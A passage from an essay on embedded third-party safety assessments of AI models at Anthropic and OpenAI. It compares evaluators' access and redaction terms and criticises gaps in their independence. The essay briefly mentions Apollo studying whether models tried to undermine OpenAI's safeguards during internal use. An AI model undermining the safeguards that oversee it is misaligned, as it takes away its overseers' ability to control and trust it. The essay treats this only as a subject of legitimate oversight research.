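| METR at Anthropic | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
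| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI, and OpenAI can request redactions |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the promise, although METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR began work on its report on the pace of Anthropic's research before this arrangement, so the report isn't a product of it.

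Anthropic's choice of Accenture is easier to criticize. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the consulting firm's evaluations and that the companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture's conclusions turn out more reassuring than METR's, readers won't know whether the reason is Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic, the difference in access or the questions each evaluator asked.

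OpenAI has kept less of its promise. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. METR will start with a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged is narrower than what METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles technical help more than an audit.

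Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and choose which employees they meet. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. Screening assessors for security is reasonable when they will see unreleased models, but letting OpenAI choose which employees they meet is harder to defend.

OpenAI responded in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak with other employees. The law didn't require OpenAI to admit outside assessors, and some of the questions they will study are good ones. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during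 internal use.

Even so, the terms make biased findings much easier to detect than overrides. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is a good way to find a weak method. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

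Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack either. That is a serious gap for anyone looking for an override, because a warning and a manager's reply may exist only there. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alarming result, Apollo might need OpenAI's confirmation to report it. Apollo could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which would be a clue.

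Companies want time to fix problems before findings are published, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such time. The delay protects the public if a finding would help criminals. But anyone who later repeats the test on the repaired model will get a better result and may wrongly suspect the assessor of exaggerating. Each report should therefore identify the version tested and give the date the company received the finding. The date would also help show what managers knew when they made their next decision.

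Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had urged the company to keep Altman's promise. In October, OpenAI said on X that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, according to KJZZ. A second stage could test that commitment: OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to information on how test results inform release decisions. If OpenAI provides the test results with their dates, along with the decisions, Transluce could look directly for an override.
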